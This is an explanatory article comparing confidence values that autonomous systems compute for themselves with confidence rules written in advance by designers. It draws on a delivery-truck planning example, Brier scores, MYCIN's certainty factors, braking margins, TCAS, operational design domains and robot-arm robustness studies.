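# Self-assessed confidence in autonomous systems compared with confidence rules written by designers

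## What a confidence assessment is and who can supply it

An autonomous system is a machine or program, such as a delivery robot, an uncrewed aircraft or a software agent, that chooses its own actions to complete a task a person has given it. The person assigning the task has to decide whether to let the system do it now, or to wait, supervise more closely or send something else. A confidence assessment is a statement or number that informs this decision by estimating how well the system will do. Designers can set this estimate before the system goes into use, with a table or rule called a designer-specified rule. The system can also compute its self-assessed confidence, a value for the case at hand, from its own models, experience and sensor readings.

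In *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), which announced a programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, programme manager Jiangying Zhou asked, "Under what conditions do you let the machine do its job?" Zhou gave the example of a rider choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car reports that it distinguishes people from objects with 90 percent accuracy in such conditions, and that it has done so more than 1,000 times. The other reports 99 percent accuracy from fewer than 100 outings. If the 99 percent comes from those outings alone, it reflects about one mistake, and a couple of bad nights would change it substantially. The rider therefore needs to know both the accuracy and the amount of evidence behind it for rainy nights specifically, because an average over all driving would hide how each car performs in those conditions.

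*Dave…I can assure you …that it's going to be all right …* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2017) treats autonomy as delegation. The supervisor needs to know whether the system can carry out the user's goals within the user's constraints. A supervisor who must follow every step of the machine's reasoning has gained little by delegating, so the rider does not need to know how either car recognises a pedestrian.

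### Competence, context and confidence

Competence is how well a system can actually do a given task in a given context. Context means the conditions of the task, including the surroundings, the starting state and the hardware. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, count hardware as context because they reserve the word "agent" for the algorithms, models and data. The same software can then be competent on a cool processor and fail on one that overheats on a humid afternoon. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment*, similarly define self-assessment as detecting or predicting success in a particular environment, with the robot's particular sensors, computing resources and moving parts. DARPA's *CAML*, a summary of the now-complete programme that Zhou announced, also includes experience in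 competence, along with skills and reliability in changing surroundings.

Confidence is an estimate of competence, and it can be wrong. In *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2018) define self-confidence as an agent's "perceived ability to achieve assigned goals", allowing for uncertainty about the world, the agent's own state, and its reasoning and execution. They compare the agent to an athlete, who may be very able but expect to lose because they are too far behind. A weak and naive player may expect to win, but nobody should trust that expectation. Likewise, a robot may have low confidence in a task because its planning software is poor or because no software could do the task well.

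### The delivery truck

The 2024 paper by Israelsen and colleagues illustrates this with a driverless truck that has to deliver doughnuts across a road network. A motorcycle gang roams the same roads and steals the doughnuts if it intercepts the truck. Roadside sensors help to locate the gang. (The 2017 survey by Israelsen and Ahmed used a more military version, in which an unmanned vehicle leads a small convoy past a hostile pursuer.) A dispatcher, who knows little about the truck's software, can approve the run or cancel it before it starts.

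The planning software models the job as a Markov decision process, which describes a task in terms of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. Each state consists of the truck's position and the gang's position. The actions are to go straight, turn left, turn right, go back or stay put. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities don't depend on earlier history. Rewards are numbers that encode what the user wants. The truck gets −100 for each step on the road, −1,000 if the gang catches it and +1,000 on arrival. A truck that arrives after six steps on the road therefore collects 1,000 − 600 = 400, while one caught after four steps gets −400 − 1,000 = −1,400. This model assumes that the sensors always reveal where the gang is. When they don't, the problem becomes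 partially observable, which makes it harder.

A policy is a rule that tells the system which action to take in each state. Solving the decision process means finding the policy with the highest expected value from each state s:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over all possible outcomes, and γ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. An exact solution takes too long on a large map, so designers use an approximate policy.

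Israelsen and colleagues say they picked the reward values arbitrarily, for illustration, which matters once someone uses those values to judge the truck. Suppose the dispatcher accepts any run with an undiscounted total reward of zero or more. Each step subtracts 100, so the truck passes if it arrives within ten steps. In the 2018 version of the problem, each step subtracted only 1, so the same cut-off would allow a thousand steps. The dispatcher's cut-off is a competency standard, the level of result or behaviour that people choose to count as good enough. A standard on the reward scale means little until someone translates it into steps, minutes or deliveries.

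The truck also shows why confidence and probability of success are different quantities. Suppose that on one map the truck arrives after nine steps in nine runs out of ten, for a total of +100, and that in the tenth run the gang catches it after four steps, for −1,400. The probability of meeting the standard is 0.9, but each success clears the standard by only one step, and the average result is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,400 = −50. Conversely, Israelsen and colleagues give a case with equal chances of landing 25 points above the standard or 5 points below it. The average gain is five times the average loss, and their measure of confidence is clearly positive. They take the idea from engineering, where confidence in a design grows with its margins and shrinks with the uncertainties around it. A report of "0.9" might therefore be a probability of success or a score that also weighs how large the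 successes and failures are, and the dispatcher has to know which.

### Four parts of a confidence scheme

Any confidence scheme has four parts: a competency standard, a formula or rule that turns facts about a case into a value, the value for the present case, and an action that someone or something takes based on that value. Separating them makes it easier to see how much of the "self-assessment" the system does itself.

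| Part | In the truck example | Supplier under a designer-specified rule | Supplier under self-assessed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competency standard | Arrive within ten steps, uncaught | People | People |
| Formula or rule | The way from a map and starting positions to a number | Designers | Usually designers, sometimes with training data |
| Value for this case | 0.7 for this morning's run | Designers, before use | The system, at the time |
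| Action | Approve or cancel | The dispatcher, or a preset cut-off | The dispatcher, or a preset cut-off |

Under both approaches, people normally set the standard, which may come from a user, a company policy, a design specification or a legal body. For the truck, Israelsen and colleagues list candidates such as delivery time, the rate of successful deliveries, the share of damaged doughnuts, and the number of police tickets and complaints. A bakery owner and a city official could disagree about whether the truck was competent during the same week of driving without either being mistaken. The evaluator who applies the standard can be a person, a separate monitoring program or the agent itself. When the agent evaluates itself, an external standard at least prevents it from changing the standard. In *Competency Self-Assessments for a Learning-based Autonomous Aircraft System* (Conlon, Acharya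 and colleagues, 2025), for example, the user specifies mission outcomes for an uncrewed surveillance aircraft, and the aircraft's software estimates its ability to meet or exceed them.

The main difference is who produces the value. A designer's rule might assign 0.9 to maps with fewer than twenty junctions and 0.6 to all others. The truck's computer may look up the number, but people chose both numbers before they had seen this morning's map. Under self-assessment, the computer could instead simulate the planned run many times on this morning's map, from this morning's starting positions, and derive the value from the results. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) presents this as an advance over earlier schemes with hand-coded values, because experts no longer have to assign a value to every scenario the system might meet.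 This reduces experts' work, but people still write the formula, the rewards and usually the model of the gang's behaviour, and a bad model gives a bad value. Many cases also fall between the two approaches. A rule with two branches can grow to two hundred, each using live sensor readings, until whether the designers or the system produced the number is a matter of taste.

Israelsen and colleagues argued in 2018 that a complex system should judge its own competence at the moment of use, because the job is too demanding for most users. The Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for estimating something like an aircraft's position from noisy sensors, is a precedent. It outputs its estimate with a figure for the likely error, and Israelsen and Ahmed use it as their model for a robot's trust in itself. But engineers rely on that error figure because they have tuned the filter and compared the figure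 with simulations, where they know the true position, and with real sensor data. A truck's self-reported confidence of 0.7 needs the same sort of check.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the deliveries to which the truck's software gives 80 percent, about 80 percent should succeed. A common measure of the quality of such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between each stated probability p and what happened, o, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Over N tasks it is

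Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

A lower score is better, and 0 is perfect. The table below applies the score to five deliveries, using invented numbers. The truck computes a separate probability for each delivery, while a designer's rule assigns 0.6 to all of them.

| Delivery | Computed probability | Outcome | Squared gap | Squared gap for a fixed 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
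| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Average | | | **0.188** | **0.24** |

Three of the five deliveries succeeded, so the fixed 0.6 is perfectly calibrated on this sample. It still scores worse than the computed values because the dispatcher cannot use it to tell delivery 1 from delivery 5. The designer's rule would have scored better if the truck had computed 0.9 every time, which would have given the truck a score of 0.33. Five deliveries are also far too few for a serious test, because a system with a true success rate of 0.8 makes exactly four deliveries out of five only about 41 percent of the time.

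The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, gave an example of ten forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. The forecaster's varying probabilities scored 0.19, compared with 0.42 for a forecast of 0.3 every time. (The original formula adds the gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the modern ones.) Brier warned that forecasts can match the observed frequencies well without being useful. The most useful forecasts are generally near 0 or 1, where they distinguish one occasion from another.

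Brier also wanted a score that a forecaster could not improve by shading the numbers, and a little algebra shows why this one works. If the real chance of success is q and the system reports p, the expected squared gap is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The report affects only the first term, which is zero when p equals q, so overstatement and hedging both worsen the expected score. The term q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the delivery is, and it equals 0.16 when q is either 0.8 or 0.2.

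A poor performer can therefore be well calibrated and score well. A truck that completes one delivery in five and reports 0.2 each time has a Brier score of (4 × 0.04 + 0.64)/5 = 0.16. This is better than the 0.188 of the truck in the table, although that truck completed three deliveries. A truck that completes four in five and reports 0.8 also gets 0.16. As Israelsen and colleagues point out, the score doesn't measure whether the agent does the task well. If the truck that completes four in five reported 0.2 instead, its score would worsen to 0.52, and a dispatcher who believed the reports would cancel runs that mostly would have succeeded. The accurate 0.2 from the poor performer is still useful because the dispatcher can cancel the run and keep the cargo.

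## How designers write confidence rules in advance

Hutchins, Cummings and colleagues coined the term "machine self-confidence" in 2015 for a scheme in which human experts supplied the confidence values. According to Israelsen and colleagues, designers set the values for each system, and a display alerted the operator to gaps in the machine's perception or decision-making during a task.

Designers can use expert scores to set confidence rules before a system goes into use. They can also attach a number to each step in a chain of reasoning, require a margin on a measured quantity such as distance, or list the conditions in which the system may operate at all.

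### Scores assigned by experts

The 2015 paper *Representing Autonomous Systems' Self-Confidence through Competency Boundaries* divides a system into its sensors, its planners and its actuators (the motors and other parts that move it). Each part works only in some conditions, and the limits of those conditions are its competency boundaries. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), an early version of the survey by Israelsen and Ahmed, gives the example of a GPS receiver, which is highly competent under open sky and nearly useless in a tunnel or a building. Experts rate the parts on a Likert scale, an ordered set of answers such as "very low" to "very high".

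The operator sees the ratings on a "trust annunciator panel". As Israelsen and Ahmed describe it, the panel's indicators show how uncertain the sensors are, how this affects the quality of their output, and what it means for the mission. A parallel set of indicators covers the planning algorithm. Separate indicators make sense because the same sensor problem can affect the mission more in one place than in another. In a tunnel without exits, the doughnut truck can lose its position fix and still deliver on time, since there is only one way to go. If it loses the fix at a junction under a bridge, it could take the wrong road.

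Such a table grows quickly when it has to cover combinations of conditions. Suppose the truck's designer distinguishes three levels each of light, rain, traffic, road surface, satellite reception and roadside sensor coverage. Rating each condition separately takes 18 entries, while rating every combination takes 3⁶ = 729. The 18-entry table misses cases in which two mild problems add up to a serious one, such as poor satellite reception on a road where rain has hidden the lane markings.

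A Likert score also doesn't correspond to a fixed success rate, so nobody can check the accuracy of a "4" against the results of twenty deliveries. A Brier score can't be calculated until someone assigns each level a probability. Averaging the ratings is doubtful too, since a truck rated "5" for its camera and "1" for its brakes is not moderately competent. The early version of the survey criticises the scheme on similar grounds, for lacking formal foundations and a clear way to extend it to other domains.

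It also reports an experiment by Kaniarasu and colleagues in which hand-set values did help. Participants drove a robot along a course, switching between partial and full autonomy, while an on-screen indicator read "high", "neutral" or "low", depending on the mode in which the experimenters were running the robot. The indicator reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. But the experimenters knew what it should read because they had decided how the robot would behave, an advantage nobody has outside a laboratory.

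### Certainty factors in MYCIN

Edward Shortliffe, Bruce Buchanan and colleagues at Stanford University developed MYCIN, a 1970s computer program that advised doctors on bacterial infections. Its confidence numbers rated a diagnosis rather than the program's own ability, but a doctor would use either kind of rating in much the same way, to decide how far to rely on the advice.

The program contained several hundred if-then rules taken from specialists. One rule covered bacteria that keep the violet dye in a Gram stain, are round and grow in chains. When all three findings were certain, the rule gave the conclusion "streptococcus" a certainty factor of 0.7, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true). If any finding was in doubt, the program multiplied the rule's factor by that of the least certain finding. If that finding had a factor of 0.8, the rule's support for the conclusion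 fell to 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

Often several rules supported the same organism. MYCIN combined two positive factors a and b as

combined factor = a + b(1 − a)

With factors of 0.7 and 0.4, the result is 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82. The first rule leaves a gap of 0.3 below certainty, and the second closes 40 percent of that gap. Taking the rules in the other order gives 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6, which is also 0.82. Partial evidence cannot push the total past 1, however much of it there is. MYCIN therefore falls between the two approaches, because specialists set the number on each rule and the program calculated the total for each patient.

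The trouble starts with what a factor of 0.7 means. Shortliffe and Buchanan defined a positive factor through probabilities, as the share of the remaining doubt about a hypothesis h that the evidence e removes:

factor = (P(h given e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

This factor measures a change in belief, and a large change can still leave a hypothesis improbable. Suppose a test raises the probability of one organism from 0.5 to 0.6 and that of a rival from 0.05 to 0.35. The first gets a factor of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and the second 0.3/0.95 = 0.32, so the less likely organism gets the higher factor. Adams raised this objection in 1976. It matters most if doctors read the factors as probabilities, or if some of the specialists did so when supplying them.

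Adams also examined the assumptions behind the combining rule. From the definition and Bayes' theorem,

1 − factor = P(e given not h) / P(e)

If two findings are independent, both among all patients and among patients without the organism, these ratios multiply. The combined factor is then 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), which is MYCIN's formula in another form. If the findings are not independent, the formula counts the same evidence more than once. For example, ten rules with a factor of 0.2 each combine to 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89, but if all ten restate one observation about one culture, the total should still be 0.2.

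David Heckerman showed in the 1980s that the combining rule is more consistent if the factor is defined as 1 − 1/λ. The likelihood ratio, λ, is how many times more probable the evidence is when the organism is present than when it is absent. A factor of 0.7 then corresponds to λ = 3.3, which raises a prior probability of 10 percent to only 27 percent. The arithmetic stays the same, but a doctor cannot judge how likely the diagnosis is from the factor alone.

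The first version of MYCIN also handled contrary evidence badly. It totaled the support for a hypothesis and subtracted the total evidence against it. If many rules together brought the support to 0.999, a single contrary rule with a strength of 0.8 would cut the result to 0.199. The program ignored any result at or below 0.2, so one rule could cancel all the others. The developers later replaced the subtraction with a formula that gives 0.995 in this case.

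MYCIN still gave good advice. In a blinded evaluation in 1979, infectious-disease experts judged 65 percent of its treatment recommendations for meningitis acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 percent for five Stanford specialists. This is weak evidence for the certainty factors themselves. When the developers rounded every rule's factor to 0, 0.5 or 1 and reran ten cases, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine, but the treatment changed in only three. One antibiotic often covers several organisms, so the choice of drug could stay the same despite large errors in the numbers. A dispatcher who has to approve or cancel a single run has no option that covers both possibilities, so errors in the numbers could more easily change the decision.

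### Margins on measured quantities

A much older way to build confidence into a design is to leave room for error. A cable that breaks at 10 tonnes and carries 2 has a factor of safety of 5. Israelsen and colleagues borrow this idea for their computed confidence, and add that designers need well-calibrated models of the uncertainties a margin has to cover. Israelsen and Ahmed point to a similar practice in control engineering. The gain margin of a feedback controller, such as an autopilot, is the extra amplification the loop can take before it becomes unstable, and the phase margin is the extra lag it can take.

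A margin becomes a rule for use once the system compares it with a live measurement. Take a truck approaching a stationary obstacle at speed v. If its computer needs a time t to react and its brakes slow it at a rate a, it needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/(2a)

A truck travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with half a second to react and braking at 6 m/s², needs 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 metres to stop. A designer might round this up and have the truck brake whenever an obstacle is within 60 metres, which leaves 16.7 metres to spare. On a wet road where the brakes manage only 3 m/s², the truck needs 76.7 metres, so under the same rule it starts braking 16.7 metres too late. The distance sensor works perfectly in both cases, but the rule fails on the wet road because the designer assumed a value for road grip, which nothing on the truck measures. Setting the limit at 80 metres would cover the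 wet road, but the truck would then brake needlessly on dry roads.

TCAS, the standard collision warning system in airliners, shows how designers patch such rules. It calculates the time until two aircraft meet by dividing the distance between them by their closing speed. Above 20,000 feet, it alerts the crew to nearby traffic at 48 seconds and tells them to climb or descend at 35 seconds. A time limit alone would be inadequate for two aircraft drifting together on almost parallel courses. If they are one nautical mile apart and closing at 10 knots, the calculation gives them six minutes, yet a slight turn by either could bring them together within seconds. The designers therefore added a minimum distance that triggers the alert at any closing speed. They also shortened the time limits at low altitude, where aircraft routinely fly closer together and long limits would cause constant false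 alarms.

The measured quantity can also be the state of the sensors, which an aircraft without a pilot relies on to perceive its surroundings. In *Relating Sensor Degradation to Vehicle Situational Awareness for Autonomous Air Vehicle Certification*, Costello and Xu (2021) hypothesise that as the sensors degrade, the aircraft's awareness of its surroundings at some point becomes too poor for sound decisions. They use a simulation of a simple sensor network to find that point. Designers could write the result into the aircraft as a limit. This limit would be better grounded than an expert's "4 out of 5", but only to the extent that the simulated sensors fail as real ones do.

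Crossing a margin can trigger a warning, a stop or a switch to a simpler backup controller. Designers can also have a robot check the assumptions behind its margins as it works. *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, by Cao, Gautam and colleagues, proposes a similar method.

### The operational design domain

Designers of self-driving vehicles specify the conditions under which a vehicle may operate, such as road types, speeds, weather and times of day. These conditions make up the vehicle's operational design domain. The domain is a very coarse confidence rule, because designers consider the vehicle competent enough to drive within it and make no such claim about driving outside it.

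UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, sets outer limits for cars that steer, brake and accelerate on motorways while the driver does something else. The road must exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The first version capped the speed at 60 km/h, and an amendment that took effect in 2023 raised it to 130 km/h. Within these limits, each manufacturer declares the conditions that its own system can handle. The regulation also specifies how the car must behave when it leaves those conditions.

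| Event | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| A known limit approaches, such as the motorway exit on the planned route | Ask the driver to take over, early enough to stop before the limit if nobody responds |
| An unplanned condition arises, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings | Ask the driver to take over on detecting it |
| The driver unfastens the seat belt or leaves the seat | Ask the driver to take over |
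| The driver does not respond | Wait at least 10 seconds from the request, then slow to a stop with the hazard lights on, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s² |

These figures determine how far ahead the car has to detect a limit. At 60 km/h it covers 167 metres in 10 seconds and needs another 35 to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s², so the request has to come about 200 metres before a known limit. At 130 km/h the distance is about 525 metres. A map can easily give that much notice of a motorway exit, but a camera may not detect a patch of fog that early, in which case the car has to slow down or brake harder.

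In cars with less automation, the driver has to do more to enforce the limits that designers set. *Is partially automated driving a bad idea* describes systems that free the driver's hands and feet but not necessarily the mind, because the driver must be ready to take over whenever the car nears the limits of its domain. The driver may have had nothing to do for an hour before that happens.

Many boundaries are also hard to measure. In September 2021, California's Department of Motor Vehicles authorised two companies to run commercial services with self-driving cars in San Francisco. Cruise could drive between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. at up to 30 miles per hour, and Waymo could use roads with speed limits of up to 65. Both could operate in rain and light fog. A car can check the time or a speed limit exactly, but to check for "light fog", designers must define it in terms of visibility and give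 the car a sensor that can measure it. The thickness of fog may also vary along a single street.

A vehicle can also fail well within its domain's limits on weather, speed and time of day. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The car's software misclassified the impact as a side collision and followed the rule its designers had written for that case, which was to pull over out of traffic. In doing so, the car dragged her about 20 feet.

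### Advantages of settling the rule beforehand

The main attraction of all these rules is that people can read and dispute them before the system acts. A regulator who thinks 10 seconds is too short for a sleepy driver can point to the figure and propose another. MYCIN's users could ask the program how it had reached a conclusion and see the rules it had applied, so a specialist who disagreed with the 0.7 for streptococcus knew which rule to change.

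Written rules are also easier to test. A tester can check a 60-metre braking rule with obstacles at 59, 60 and 61 metres and be fairly sure that the rule itself works. For rules in formal logic, software can sometimes prove that a system will always meet its specification. Israelsen and colleagues accept that such proofs give yes-or-no guarantees where chance plays no part. But they say most users and designers find the logic hard to write, and the computation becomes unmanageable in problems like the doughnut delivery, where the gang moves at random. Testing the machine that follows a rule is also a much bigger task than testing the rule. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research body, describe an explosion in the number of possible combinations of inputs, memory contents, mission contexts and actions.

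A rule that looks up a value or compares a distance with a limit runs in a tiny fraction of a second, even on the cheapest processor. It also returns the same answer whenever it gets the same inputs, which simulation doesn't automatically do. If the truck's true chance of success is 0.7 and its computer estimates this from 100 random runs, the standard error is about 0.05, so the dispatcher could easily see 0.66 on one attempt and 0.74 on the next, even if nothing on the road has changed. More runs narrow the spread but take longer. Repeatability also helps investigators establish, after an accident, what the system would have shown the operator.

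Expert rules are most valuable for dangers too rare to appear in a system's own records. Suppose the truck has crossed a bridge 300 times without incident. That record is still compatible with a 1 percent risk of disaster on each trip, because at that level of risk a run of 300 safe crossings would happen about 5 percent of the time. A local engineer who knows that the road floods whenever the dam upstream releases water can write "do not cross during a release" on the first day, without any data from the truck. But if the city later raises the bridge, the outdated rule will stay in the table until somebody deletes it.

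## Why fixed rules miss changes in task, environment and context

Hand-assigned values, such as those of Hutchins and colleagues, require experts to foresee every scenario. This is a bigger problem than an outdated entry about one bridge, which is easy to correct once somebody spots it. Planning software has to work through each scenario anyway in order to act, and Israelsen and Ahmed propose reusing the information this produces. The doughnut truck's computer already needs the map, gang model and policy for driving, and it can also use them to predict how the run will end. On a new map it repeats the calculation, so no expert has to rate the map.

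Fixed rules can also miss changes to the task. Carrying bread or medical supplies instead of doughnuts makes the delivery no harder, as Israelsen and colleagues point out. But a late request to save fuel, avoid potholes or keep strictly to the speed limits could make it harder, and an extra stop on the far side of town could too. Once someone enters the stop in the planner, the predicted arrival time gets later and the computed confidence falls. A table indexed by map and weather still gives the same value because it has no column for stops.

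This advantage is limited to what the planner's model includes. Israelsen and colleagues mention that the truck's designers may have left out the effect of unusual weather on the roadside sensors. In that case, the computer would plan and rate the run as if the sensors were working normally.

### Counting the combinations

A table that covers every combination of five conditions, with four levels of each, needs 4⁵ = 1,024 entries. Rating each level separately avoids this, but the designer then needs a rule for combining the ratings, and the obvious one is multiplication. If 90 percent of runs succeed in good conditions, 80 percent in heavy rain and 70 percent with poor satellite reception, the predicted success rate for rain and poor reception together is 0.8 × 0.7/0.9 = 62 percent. This is right only if rain reduces the success rate by the same proportion whether reception is good or poor.

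Tests on simulated robot arms suggest that conditions often interact. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They ran one of these models, OpenVLA-OFT, 2,000 times under each of several changes, such as different lighting or a noisier camera, and 2,000 times under each pair. The success rate under a pair was consistently lower than the product of the success rates under each change alone.

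In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) tested 400 pairs of task and starting position under each of six changes separately, then under all six at once. When the changes were mild, a model called VLA-JEPA failed 13 percent of the runs with all six changes. In three quarters of those failures, it had succeeded under each change separately. Some of these failures may be due to chance, because VLA-JEPA's movements involve random draws.

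OpenVLA-OFT's movements don't, and its results are odder. With stronger changes, in 13.5 percent of cases it passed all six separate tests but failed the combined one. In another 13.75 percent, it failed at least one separate test but passed the combined one. These effects almost cancel in the totals, so a designer who looked only at those would conclude that the changes hardly interact, even though the combined result differed from what the separate tests suggested in more than a quarter of cases.

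Some evidence does favor fixed rules. *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (2023) reports tests of all 21 pairs of seven changes. For 16 pairs, the success rate was within about 6 percent of the rate under the harder change alone. A designer could therefore have rated most pairs for that system by using the lower of the two single-change success rates. But finding this out required testing the pairs, and the other five didn't fit the pattern.

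### Conditions that nobody listed

A table of confidence rules can cover only the conditions its designers thought of. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) list what engineers should consider when validating a self-driving car and warn that any such list is unlikely to be complete.

It is also hard to predict which of the listed conditions will matter. In *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated test of robot-arm models, success rates stayed between 90 and 100 percent when the brightness of the light changed by a factor of 500, but the position of the wrist camera was critical. Fei and colleagues found that changes in lighting cut the success rate of an older model, OpenVLA, from 76.5 to 4.4 percent, but that of its successor, OpenVLA-OFT, only from 97.1 to 85.8 percent. Much of the difference comes from the successor's wrist camera, which sees the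 object from close by; a version without one lost 27 points. A designer who based the new model's confidence rule for lighting on the old model's results would have greatly overestimated the effect of lighting.

An entry can also be right for a reason that stops holding when the task changes. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 81.5 percent of runs after Fei and colleagues reworded its instructions. On one set of tasks, it did about as well with the instruction left blank, which suggests that it wasn't relying on the language. When they named a different target in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the model often kept reaching for the original object. A high score for "reworded instructions" would have been accurate only while the target stayed the same.

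Israelsen and colleagues doubt that designers can handle such changes by listing their assumptions and having the system check them. A sophisticated system rests on a huge number of assumptions, and checking them all could take more computing than making the decisions. Designers also can't know in advance which assumptions will matter. A broken assumption may lower the chance of success without removing it. For example, the truck could still get through if the gang's motorcycles broke down. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of AI agents, argues that people need to keep track of only the critical assumptions, not every background belief. That makes the job more manageable, but somebody still has to work out which assumptions are critical.

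Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, tested how well checks written by AI agents detect when a change in the environment makes a program fail. The agents wrote programs for five kinds of task, including playing arcade games and managing an online service. In some versions, they also had to state what each program relied on and add checks that ran at every step. The researchers then changed the environment, for example by altering what an action did, and counted a failure whenever a program kept less than half of its original score. For programs written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the checks raised no alarm in 52 to 89 percent of failures in four of the tasks, but detected all eight failures in the fifth.

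A much simpler rule, which sounded an alarm whenever the number of successes fell below half the usual level, did better. It missed only 7 to 9 percent of failures in the three tasks where the checks did badly and the program could observe its own results. This rule is as fixed as the others, but its author doesn't have to guess which assumption will break. However, it can react only after results have worsened, which is too late for a dispatcher deciding whether to send the truck. A third method sounded an alarm at any unusual reading. It caught most failures in the same three tasks, but it also sounded an alarm in 52 to 69 percent of the cases where a program still worked despite the change, which supports the point that a broken assumption often does little harm.

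Poor instructions explain part of the result. When the researchers told Codex that a broken check was the only thing that would call it back, the share of failures its new programs missed fell from 69 to 6 percent in one game and from 95 percent to zero in a report-compiling task. Three open models given the same information still missed 84 to 100 percent.

### What one value per category costs in accuracy

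The Brier score shows how much accuracy a fixed value gives up. For runs with different real chances q and stated chances p, averaging the expected squared gap over all of them gives

expected Brier score = E[q(1 − q)] + E[(p − q)²]

The first term, the unpredictability of the runs, is the same whether the probability comes from a table or a self-assessment. Any difference between the two comes from the second term, the loss from stating the wrong probability.

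Now suppose that a table gives every run in a category the same value c. If m is the average real chance in that category, the loss is

E[(c − q)²] = (c − m)² + Var(q)

The designer can remove the first part by setting c equal to m, which makes the entry perfectly calibrated. The variance of q remains, and it is the smallest loss that any single entry can have. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, call this remainder the grouping loss. In their example, a calibrated test assigns a 60 percent risk of cancer to a group of people. Everyone in one part of the group could have cancer, while only 20 percent of those in another part do.

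Suppose the truck's lookup table has a category called "short routes by day". In this invented example, half the runs in the category are on clear roads, with a real chance of success of 0.95, and half go through roadworks, with a real chance of 0.55. The best single entry for the category is the average, 0.75. One morning there is fog, which the lookup table doesn't cover, and the real chance drops to 0.35. The truck's computer still looks up 0.75. The table below compares this entry with two possible self-assessments.

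| Source of the stated chance | Loss on the usual runs | Loss in fog |
|---|---|---|
| Table entry of 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Self-assessment that is always off by 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Self-assessment that is always 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.36 |

The self-assessment with the small error is easily the best, and the overconfident one is worse than the table in both columns. On the usual runs, computing a value helps as long as its typical error stays below 0.2, the standard deviation of the real chances. That limit can be much lower: if the real chances in the category were 0.78 and 0.72, the best entry would lose only 0.0009, and a self-assessment off by 0.1 would lose eleven times as much. Computed confidence is worth having only where it loses less than the table. The result for fog also depends on the error staying at 0.1 in conditions that may be new to the system, where many systems become overconfident.

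Grouping loss leads to bad decisions as well as bad scores. Suppose a successful delivery earns 3 and a failed one loses 7, so a run is worth approving when its chance of success is at least 0.7. If every run is given a confidence of 0.75, the dispatcher approves them all and earns an average of 0.5. Raising the cut-off to 0.8 cancels them all and earns nothing. A dispatcher who could tell the two kinds of run apart would send only the trucks on clear roads and earn 2.5 on each, or 1.25 averaged over all the runs. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, show that in general, when a calibrated value covers groups with different chances of success, choosing a better cut-off can't recover the loss.

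### Refining and updating the table

Designers can eliminate the loss of 0.04 by splitting the category into clear roads and roadworks, but only because that split follows the real difference. Suppose a designer has no data on roadworks and instead splits the runs into morning and afternoon, with 80 percent of the easy runs in the morning and 80 percent of the hard ones in the afternoon. The best entries are then 0.87 and 0.63, and the loss falls only to 0.0256 because each half still mixes easy and hard runs. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that, in general, a split recovers the variance between the parts and leaves the variance within them.

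Every split also leaves less data for each entry. If a designer has 1,000 trial runs and four entries, each entry rests on 250 runs, and the expected squared error from chance alone is about 0.75 × 0.25/250 = 0.00075 for an entry near 0.75. With 1,024 entries, there is about one run for each, and the error rises to 0.19, far more than the 0.04 that splitting was supposed to remove. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 19 runs per entry, or nearly 19,500 in total. Sawada and Kasahara needed 10,400 simulated runs for each model, and at each strength they tested only one of the 57 possible combinations of two or more changes. Experts can fill the gaps by judgement, which takes less work, but then nobody knows how large the errors are.

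Another option is to make the system less sensitive to its surroundings, so that a coarse table does less harm. In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap*, increasing the number of training environments from 5 to 100 cut the largest drop in success rate from 40 percentage points to less than 10. More training helps with some changes more than others. Fei and colleagues trained a model on over 20,000 additional examples, which raised its success rate with a moved camera from 55.6 to 92.8 percent. When the arm started from an unfamiliar position, the rate rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 percent.

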